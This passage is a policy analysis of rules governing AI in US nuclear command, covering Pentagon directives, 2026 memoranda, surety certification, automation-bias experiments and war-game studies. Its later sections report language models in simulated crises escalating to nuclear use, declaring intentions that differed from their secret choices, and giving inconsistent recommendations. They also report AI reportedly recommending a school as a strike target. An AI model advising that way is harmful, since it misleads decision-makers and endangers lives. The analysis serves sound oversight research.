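The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

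The central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the department has never formally defined. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation.

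The directive is stricter about who must approve a weapon. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. Unless an exception applies, the under secretary for policy, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research must approve such a weapon before formal development. Before the military fields it, the first two officials and the under secretary for acquisition must approve it again. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can restart the approval process.

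This review is demanding, but it is not a ban. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, noted that the directive did not require a human in the loop. The Nuclear Posture Review does require one, so it is stricter for nuclear decisions.

The directive is a rule for drones and missiles, and it applies awkwardly to a whole system of nuclear command. It might not require senior reviews of the automated system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. The better reading is that the software would select targets, since it would decide which of the President's prepared responses fitted the attack. But one could argue that the system was only semi-autonomous, because the President would have chosen the targets in advance. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage "specific target groups that have been selected by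 an operator", and it does not need the senior reviews.

The summary tool is a much clearer case. The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and the tool has no weapon attached and cannot select or engage a target.

Hays notes that the Air Force has officially designated NC3 a weapon system, so a lawyer might argue that Directive 3000.09 covers the tool. The designation shows that the Air Force thinks the network must work as dependably as a bomber, but it does not settle whether the network is a weapon under the directive. Even if it were, the directive's definitions would still depend on selecting and engaging targets, which the tool does not do because it only writes sentences.

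Weapons rules of this kind focus on the moment when a machine might use force. A machine looks safe under them if a person has to make the decision to use force. Advisory software always leaves that decision to a person, so it can pass without much scrutiny even when it determines what that person believes.

This is frustrating because the directive's safeguards would suit the summary tool rather well. Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must use data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. The weapons must give operators "transparent feedback on system status" and be tested against adversaries who adapt. A designer who followed those rules for the summary tool would probably make it show the radar outage.

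On June 5, 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. Gallego asked how the department would manage the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their own judgment.

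The deadline passed on September 3, and no revised directive appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is the best guide to current policy. A new version could close the gap or widen it. Just Security has called on the Pentagon to explain how the directive applies to AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders, which the present definitions leave unclear. This matters because AI was already being used in the war in Iran to advise on steps that come before anyone aims a weapon.

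### The 2024 framework and its replacement

The Biden administration came closest to a specific rule on AI in nuclear command. In October 2024, it issued a framework for AI in national security under a presidential directive, National Security Memorandum 25. The framework prohibited agencies from several uses of AI, including removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions on nuclear use.

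The wording came from the 2022 pledge and left the same uncertainty about what counted as "critical". But the framework turned a statement of nuclear policy into an AI rule that agencies had to follow when choosing and reviewing software. An official who proposed the summary tool would at least have had to show who checked its output before it reached the President's advisers, though pointing to the officer with one minute to read it could have satisfied the rule.

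Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The framework was the main public guidance under Memorandum 25, so Trump's memorandum almost certainly rescinded the framework's nuclear prohibition too.

The nuclear prohibition most likely disappeared because it belonged to a larger policy that the administration wanted to replace. Its disappearance does not mean that the White House objected to it. Trump's stated complaints were about bureaucracy, dependence on single vendors and slow access to new technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on the memorandum, says the Biden document burdened the government with "ideological mandates". The 2022 pledge was a separate document, and American diplomats had renewed a similar promise eight months earlier.

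The public text of Trump's memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. It does contain general standards that would apply to the summary tool, whether or not anyone calls the tool a weapon. AI that national security agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and Trump defined each term:

| Standard | What it means in the memorandum | What it would ask of the summary tool |
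|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required under given conditions | Summarizes ordinary warnings accurately |
| Robust | Keeps up its performance in varied conditions, including unintended ones | Still works when sensors fail or an enemy feeds them false data |
| Steerable | Staff can shape its behavior toward set objectives | Mentions missing data when told to |
| Controllable | Staff can monitor it and correct it | Lets somebody notice a misleading summary and fix it |

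Robustness is the hardest of these standards to meet, because a nuclear attack would probably damage the sensors and links that supply the data. Controllability is a good standard for everyday tools, which people can correct after a mistake, but it offers less protection in a nuclear crisis, where there might be no chance to correct the first serious mistake.

Trump also defined the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" and asked for a weapons directive under which AI systems respect it. This is a reasonable basis for saying that a machine may not give a launch order, but it does not address the radar outage, because everyone in the chain of command would still be a person.

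The details may be in other documents. Trump ordered a classified annex and a policy on governing AI in national security systems, both due in September, and standard methods for testing such AI, due in October. If any of these mentions nuclear command, the public may never find out. A rule on advisory software is most likely to appear in the governance policy, which should cover many kinds of computer systems rather than being built around weapons.

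Outside experts disagree about the memorandum as a whole. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, was more favorable in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, where he saw an attempt to make speed and safeguards "joint requirements". Whether that works for nuclear command will depend on the tests that agencies write, particularly on how those tests handle situations for which the agencies have no real data.

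### Hegseth's January 2026 strategy

Hegseth had already told the department to move faster. On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon issued three memos on AI, data and innovation. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as a "wartime-speed" program. (The administration also calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The Department of War (2026) addressed the AI strategy to recipients including the heads of the combatant commands, one of which is STRATCOM, so the strategy applies to STRATCOM's staff.

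Three parts of it matter for the summary tool. The first is access to general-purpose AI. The month before, the department had launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring advanced generative AI to its 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. A general tool is useful because people can find their own uses for it, but this is hard to reconcile with the 2020 principle that AI should have explicit, well-defined uses. Even if nobody ever decides to build a tool for summarizing warning data, an officer used to having AI summarize everything else might start using it for part of that job.

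The second is a new account of responsible AI. Defense One (2026) quotes Hegseth rejecting "ideological 'tuning'" that keeps a model from giving "objectively truthful responses". Truthfulness is desirable in a warning summary, but it would not be enough. The two sentences about the missiles and the radar were true but dangerous because of what they left out.

The third is the Barrier Removal Board, which will meet monthly and can waive any "non-statutory" requirement that slows the delivery of AI, GovCIO Media reports. Non-statutory requirements are those that Congress has not put into law. They include the 2020 principles, Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's own instructions on nuclear safety.

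There is no public evidence that the board has considered waiving nuclear safety rules to put a chatbot in a warning center. Presidents have also issued directives on nuclear command and safety, which a Pentagon board could not override. The more realistic worry is that the board might waive a test for an intelligence tool because the tool had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and that the tool's output might later reach STRATCOM.

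The Senate's draft defense bill would write parts of Directive 3000.09 into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That would make them harder for the board to waive. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. But the testing provisions concern fully autonomous weapons, so they would not extend the directive to AI that gives advice. NOTUS also notes that the bill does not specify what human judgment would look like.

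### Nuclear surety and the problem of certification

The Pentagon had rules to stop nuclear weapons from going off by accident or without permission long before concerns about language models arose. It calls this goal *nuclear surety*. The Defense Department updated its main instruction on the subject in December 2024, and it shares responsibility for nuclear surety with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads.

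The department has traditionally worked from four standards. There must be positive measures to prevent:

- a nuclear explosion if a weapon is in an accident
- deliberate arming or launch, unless a competent authority has directed it
- inadvertent arming or launch, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones
- theft or other failures of security.

These standards apply to any component that could arm or launch a weapon, whether it is a relay, a microchip or a neural network. This is a strength, because nobody has to decide whether a program counts as AI before applying them.

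The military uses certification to check that equipment meets such requirements. The Air Force certifies software as well as hardware, people and procedures before they can perform nuclear functions. For a simple program, an engineer can write down what it must do, find the code that does it and test each path. If the program must display "RADAR UNAVAILABLE" when a radar is off, the engineer can find that instruction and check that no other instruction overrides it.

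A language model has no such line, because its behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and an engineer cannot point to the ones that make it report a radar outage. A slightly different mixture of messages might lead it to omit the outage. Fixed settings can make the model give the same answer to the same input every time, which helps with testing, but they do not show how it will respond to untried inputs.

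Engineers therefore have to rely much more on statistics. Suppose a program has a probability *p* of making a serious mistake on each warning. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without a mistake is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below some limit, testers must run enough tests without a mistake that a program exactly at the limit would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all. The number of tests required is about 3 divided by the limit. A limit of one mistake in 10,000 warnings takes about 30,000 tests, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million.

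A computer could run 3 million simulated warnings, but they would have to resemble the warnings the tool would receive in a real attack, and nobody has a record of such an attack. If the people who wrote the simulations never imagined a radar being off for repairs during a launch, they wouldn't know from a perfect score how the tool would perform in that case.

Certification also applies to a particular version of a program. If a supplier updates the model, even to improve it, the earlier tests may no longer be good evidence. Trump's memorandum helps by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. But the memorandum and Hegseth's strategy also push agencies to adopt the newest models quickly. A nuclear command that wanted thorough certification would often have to use an older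 model than the one in the Pentagon's offices.

One way around the problem is to certify the barriers around the model instead of the model itself. Engineers could give the model a one-way feed of warning data and no connection to the equipment that sends orders or arms weapons, so nothing it wrote could launch a weapon. This separation is a strong defense against unauthorized launch and would let the military use software that nobody fully understands.

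However, it would not protect the officer who reads the model's summary and relays its words across the barrier. If the President ordered a strike because of a false warning, the strike would still meet the second surety standard, since a competent authority would have directed it.

Ordinary rules-based software could reduce this risk by displaying the status of every sensor in a fixed box beside the model's summary. An engineer could certify the box, and the officer would see that the radar was off even if the summary omitted it. The box would not catch every misleading summary, but it would show the facts that the officer most needs.

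It is also unclear how far the surety rules extend into the warning system. They apply most clearly to weapons and to equipment that can arm, launch or release them. A program that moves text between analysts may need security checks and ordinary software tests, but not the full nuclear certification required for a missile's launch equipment. The case for applying the rules is weaker for tools further from the weapon, even though those tools can still influence the decision to use it.

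### What suppliers can refuse

A supplier could fill some of these gaps by refusing to let the military use its model for certain nuclear tasks. The January strategy makes this harder. According to Defense One, it requires the research under secretary to add standard "any lawful use" language to the department's contracts for AI services.

In early 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, rejected the Pentagon's demand to use its model for "all lawful purposes". It wanted to keep its limits against using the model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Liang calls the government's actions "unprecedented" and coercive.

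Neither limit was specifically about nuclear command. The first might have kept Claude out of a system that could launch missiles by itself, but it would not obviously have prevented an officer from using Claude to summarize a warning, because a summary tool is not an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's limit therefore had the same gap as Directive 3000.09.

"Any lawful use" would also permit the tool unless some other rule forbade it, and no law clearly does. Military contracts for AI are mostly unpublished, so it is hard to know whether any other supplier's terms mention nuclear command. A supplier that now asked to restrict its AI's use in nuclear command would need an exception to the department's standard language. It would also know that Trump's memorandum requires agencies, with some exceptions, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies.

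The Pentagon has a fair argument that suppliers should not set nuclear policy. Voters did not choose the companies, and a firm that could switch off a warning tool during a crisis would be a danger. But this is a reason for the government to write the limits, and "any lawful use" restricts the Pentagon only where the law does. Nguyen similarly argues that the dispute as a whole left open whether companies, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should decide what AI may do.

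### Whether the existing rules are enough

The table covers the main rules as they appeared to stand in early December 2026.

| Rule | In force? | Does it reach the summary tool? | Who could change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 ethical principles | Yes for weapons, through Directive 3000.09; less secure elsewhere | Yes, in general terms | The Pentagon |
| Directive 3000.09 | The 2023 version, with a revision overdue | Probably not | The Pentagon, or Congress by passing a law |
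| October 2024 framework | Almost certainly rescinded | It would have, if the summary was "critical" | Already replaced |
| Trump's June 2026 memorandum | Yes | Yes, through general standards | The President |
| January 2026 AI strategy | Yes | Yes, but mainly to speed adoption | The Pentagon |
| Nuclear surety rules | Yes | Only partly, and mostly through barriers to launch | The Pentagon and the President |

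The best argument that these rules suffice is that nuclear command does not depend on any one of them. An officer who wanted to introduce the summary tool would have to get it onto a secure network, test it and persuade commanders responsible for the result. The 2022 pledge would require a human in the loop if the summary was critical. Surety rules would keep the tool away from the weapons. The people who run nuclear forces have also spent their careers worrying about this sort of failure, so they have good reasons to be careful without a new directive.

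Rules about a particular technology can also go out of date quickly. The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 two months after the release of ChatGPT, and lawyers are already unsure how it applies to AI agents. A nuclear rule written around today's language models might be just as hard to apply to the next kind of software. General duties to test equipment, understand it and keep people responsible for it will probably last longer. Classified rules may already cover the difficult cases.

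This argument is convincing about launch, because several separate rules would have to fail before software could fire a nuclear weapon by itself. Engineers have applied some of those rules for decades.

It is much less convincing about advice. The rules that cover the summary tool are broad standards that leave most of the judgment to the office that wants to use it. The stricter reviews apply only when a machine can use force. Software whose output could persuade a President to order a strike would therefore not need the approval that a new autonomous drone would. Careful officers might well catch the problem, but the rules do not ensure that every officer would.

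The public rules have an even bigger gap on the "indirect integration" that Cotton wanted researchers to study. If a regional headquarters used the model and sent STRATCOM only the finished summary, no public rule would clearly make anyone responsible for tracking that summary from one organization to the other.

The Pentagon could fix much of this without a new process by requiring senior approval, before development and again before use, for any machine-learning software whose output is meant to reach the President's nuclear advisers. The acquisition under secretary already approves autonomous weapons before the military fields them. Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the same official manages the department's NC3 portfolio and chairs the Nuclear Weapons Council, on which STRATCOM's commander sits. The review would take time, and officials would have to decide how far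 back along the chain of data it should reach. But it would at least make one person responsible for whether an officer with a minute to read could tell that the radar was off.

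## Whether AI advice leaves humans in real control

US officials say AI can advise on nuclear matters while people make the decisions. That is true in practice only if the person can reject bad advice. To do so, they need time, evidence that did not pass through the same software, and a willingness to disagree with a machine that is usually right. Public evidence exists on each of these points, although none of it comes from a nuclear command post.

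### Where the saved minutes go

Mineiro argues that every second saved gives the President another second to think. That is true only if the deadline stays the same, other people were waiting for the step that software speeds up, and nobody else uses up the saved time before the President can.

A missile already in flight sets a fixed deadline. Suppose software cuts the time warning teams need to assess satellite data from three minutes to 30 seconds. If the conference can then start two and a half minutes earlier, the President gains all of that time, which would roughly double the lowest public estimate of the time available to decide. But if the President's advisers are still joining the call, the assessment has to wait for them and some or all of the gain disappears. The gain is also small if the President wants to wait for radar confirmation.

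Software can also lead people to decide earlier. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that fast analysis would encourage fast decisions and speed up a conflict, leaving leaders with less time than before. For example, an officer with a ranked list of options four minutes after an apparent launch may feel obliged to present it at once, even though radar might show six minutes later that there was no missile.

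The war in Iran is the best recent evidence of how a military uses the time AI saves. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite reports that US Central Command used the Maven system to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They call such tools a key part of how US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period. In those accounts, at least some of the saved time went into striking more targets. An Army corps had earlier used Maven and 20 people to match a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Needing fewer people is a benefit, but it leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

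A commander in a conventional war usually has more targets waiting and can use any time AI saves on them. A President facing a missile warning has one decision to make and could use the extra minutes to consider it. That time is more likely to be lost in a slower crisis, where no incoming missile sets the deadline and each side reacts to the other.

Suppose two governments each take six hours to answer the other's moves, with three hours for staff work and three for their leaders to think. AI then makes the staff work almost instant. If both still answer after six hours, the leaders have twice as long to think. If both answer as soon as they are ready, the crisis moves twice as fast and the leaders still have only three hours to think. Cotton hopes to prepare options in minutes instead of hours, which could lead to either outcome. The outcome depends on the leaders' habits and on what they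 believe the other side is doing, which software does not control.

### What exposed the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD displayed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing.

On June 3, 1980, a faulty computer chip put false numbers into the messages that NORAD's equipment sent to other command posts. Screens at Strategic Air Command, STRATCOM's predecessor in Omaha, showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more. Bomber crews started their engines. When officers in Omaha called NORAD, its staff had no sign of an attack.

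In both cases, people found the error by checking a source of data that the fault had not affected. Stanislav Petrov had no such source in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, so he relied on what he already knew. According to Scharre in the CSIS debate, Petrov thought that a surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and might not work properly. He reported a malfunction. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines.

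Scharre argued that an AI system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its developers had trained it to do. That fairly describes a program that only classifies flashes of light. A current language model could easily flag that five missiles would be an odd way to start a nuclear war, partly because so many people have written about Petrov. It is much harder to know whether the model would detect an oddity that nobody had written about.

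AI might have helped in one of the American cases and done harm in the other. In 1980, a program that compared outgoing messages with the original sensor data would have caught the errors from the faulty chip, though ordinary rules-based software could do that. In 1979, the false data came from an exercise meant to resemble a real attack. A program trained on similar exercises to recognize attacks might have classified the data as a real attack with high confidence.

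Developers would also struggle to teach a program to recognize a failing warning system. Hruby and Miller (2021) note in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that there is very little data on warning failures, so developers would have to simulate most of the examples.

The greater danger is that shared software could remove the independent source people relied on in 1979 and 1980, a concern Reiner and Wehsener raised in 2019. An officer who called another command post for a second opinion would then get one based on the same software.

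We cannot infer from these cases how reliably people catch errors, because all three ended well and a case that ended badly might have left no one to study it.

### Why most alarms would still be false

A very accurate detector can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in a given period is one in a million. The detector catches practically every real attack and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 periods without an attack.

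If *p* is the chance of an attack, *d* the chance that the detector catches a real one and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With these numbers, the chance that an alarm is real is about 1 percent. In 100 million periods there would be about 100 attacks and 10,000 false alarms, so about 100 of the 10,100 alarms would be real. An official who heard that the detector was right in 99.99 percent of quiet periods might wrongly think that an alarm was almost certainly genuine.

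The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

| Situation | Real alarms per 100 million periods | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 100 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Better software cuts false alarms tenfold | 100 | 1,000 | About 9% |
| Original detector, plus a radar that confirms 99% of real attacks and one in 1,000 false alarms | 99 | 10 | About 91% |
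| The same radar, but a shared flaw makes it confirm half of the false alarms | 99 | 5,000 | About 2% |
| Original detector in a crisis, when the chance of attack is one in 1,000 | 100,000 | 9,990 | About 91% |

Better software is worth having because it spares officers nine out of ten false alarms. But ten of every eleven remaining alarms would be false, and officers might take them more seriously. Kahn and colleagues quote a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

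That effect could cancel the improvement. Suppose the old detector gave 10,000 false alarms and officers believed 1 percent of them, or 100. If the new detector gave only 1,000, but officers came to trust it so much that they believed 10 percent, they would still believe 100 false alarms.

An independent radar helps far more than a better detector, but a shared flaw removes nearly all of that benefit.

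The crisis row shows why Petrov was right to think about politics as well as satellites. The same alarm from the same detector is much more credible when an attack is already likely. But officers have to estimate that likelihood from intelligence that AI may have summarized. A summary that exaggerated the danger of war could make them believe a false alarm even if the warning system contained no AI. A crisis might also produce more false alarms, as forces move and an enemy jams sensors.

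### How people respond to a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the main experiment on automation bias in national security. Horowitz had warned about the problem in 2019. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had either 10 or 7 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

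Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the algorithm, those with slightly more relied on it too much, and those with the most were better at judging it. They compared this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own ability.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, because members of the public do not run warning centers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer against the picture.

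The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong AI advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. The difference is encouraging because it suggests that automation bias is not fixed and that military training may reduce it. But the study cannot show that training was the cause, because people who choose West Point may already differ from other students.

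The cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. Both groups kept a wrong answer despite correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the trials. In a warning center, the equivalent mistake would be to dismiss a real attack. Hays had used the case of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner, to warn about faster systems, but Kahn and colleagues use it as a historical example of people rejecting correct advice. They write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew overruled it.

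Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the result is less reassuring than they suggest. They chose at random whether the advice was correct, so the cadets were trusting a label that had no bearing on the adviser's accuracy. In real life, it would be sensible to trust a well-tested adviser more. An AI tool in nuclear command would come with a similar label, and the label's value would depend on whether the tests resembled a real attack.

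The easier rounds also differ from nuclear warning because a cadet could see from the wing that the AI was wrong, whereas an officer reading a summary of satellite and radar data often cannot tell. The harder rounds, in which the picture hid one of the identifying features, were closer to nuclear warning, but Kahn and colleagues left them out of this measure because nobody could check the advice. The study's design also could not detect people failing to act because a machine gave no warning, which is the danger if a filter removes a real missile from the data.

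### How language models advise in a crisis

Language models can also give bad advice, and much of the evidence comes from war games. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The experts advised the President during an imagined confrontation between the US Navy and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The models played the same game separately by simulating a whole team's discussion.

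The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed in detail. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Some of the models' choices were more aggressive than the experts'. The simulated advisers also agreed with one another far too readily, and describing them as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

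All of these models are now obsolete, and the game had no nuclear options. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes another early war game, with nuclear options, in which five models ran imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. It reports that all five could escalate suddenly and unpredictably.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 crises totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side first assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match it. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

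Peters cited this study for its finding of nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. The weapons were mostly tactical, and all-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when they were losing.

GPT-5.2's behavior also depended heavily on deadlines. It rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but used them in every game with one. In one game, it chose several nuclear strikes on the last turn and described them as "a controlled but decisive matching move". A simulated accident then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. A President who read only the model's description might not have realized how dangerous the option was.

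The change under pressure matters because people would mostly test an AI adviser in calm conditions but might need it most when they have only minutes to decide. The evidence is limited, though. Only 12 games had deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that those games also differed in other ways. The models were playing to win as heads of state, not advising a person who could refuse the advice. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and the study had no human players for comparison.

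A much larger test had less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. Depending on the model, 8 to 22 percent of answers recommended threatening to use them.

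The contrast with Payne's 95 percent is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 percent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the games themselves, in which opponents provoked each other and the models were trying to win.

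The most worrying result of the larger test, for models used as advisers, is the inconsistency of their answers. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked once would see one confident recommendation and not know that asking again might produce a very different one.

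Asking the model the same question several times and displaying all the answers would be an easy improvement, but it would not be enough, because a model can consistently give reckless advice. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the crisis scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

Small changes in wording can also change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a fictional country in the last round of a board game. In a version where the country was winning and its opponent could not retaliate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to reason only in English, the launch rate for the English prompt rose to 93 percent. An officer could add a similar instruction simply to make the reasoning easier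 to check.

Touchent ran each version only 30 times and designed the game so that launching guaranteed victory. Five of the models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language. Several had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so the results may partly reflect how models play games. Developers have since released more capable models.

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison either, so nobody knows whether experts would be more consistent on the same questions. A larger gap in the research is that the cadet study tested people who received simple advice, while the newer war games tested models with nobody to advise. To learn whether people would stay in control, researchers would have to test officers who receive a model's recommendation in a simulated crisis and have little time to question it.

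### What inquiries have found about the Minab strike

The February 2026 strike on the elementary school in Minab may be a real example of people approving bad advice from AI. But the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and most public information about AI's role comes from leaks.

The Pentagon's investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By July, members of Congress were demanding the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). A United Nations mission has reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).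 That finding about the strike's legality does not establish what the software did.

The claims about AI are less certain. Officials involved in the Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed to the strike, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter. The headline overstates their account, since the officials named AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed it. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

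David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), another partisan account of Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Hegseth's advisers told staff the report would not be released until after the November 3 elections. It does not appear to have been published by early December.

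Petraeus may be right that a person made the final decision, but that would make little difference if the leaked account is also right. A person who approved the target after looking at the same old images as the software would not have provided an independent check. It would be more useful for the inquiry to ask whether anyone saw a recent picture of the building or could tell how old the images were.

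Time pressure may not explain the failure either. The strike took place on the first day of the war, when the United States and Israel could choose when to attack. The reviewers probably did not face a deadline like the one a missile warning would impose, although they may have had many targets to review.

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World, *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, 2026). The AI checks could work well if the software uses newer images or different sources, but it will probably approve the same mistakes if it uses the same outdated records.

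### What outsiders cannot test

This evidence cannot show how well people would control AI in the actual NC3 network. None of the experiments used NC3 software, secret data or serving nuclear crews. The government does not publish its warning system's false-alarm rate, and the public does not know which AI tools, if any, nuclear crews use or how much time they have to check the output.

The real system could be safer than the experiments suggest. Crews train for years, while half of the cadets finished their survey in 12 minutes or less. A tool built for STRATCOM might also behave very differently from a commercial language model in a board game. On the other hand, none of the experiments reproduced the fear officers would feel if they thought missiles were coming, or an enemy trying to deceive both them and their software.

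The Pentagon could measure much of this. During exercises, it could give some crews an AI summary and others only the sensor reports, then present both groups with realistic simulated attacks and false warnings. It could record how often each group believed a false warning or dismissed a real one, and how long they took to decide. The military may already do this in secret, and it could probably publish the overall percentages without revealing how the equipment works. If crews with AI caught fewer false warnings than crews without it, the AI would have reduced human control, even with the same officers in the loop.
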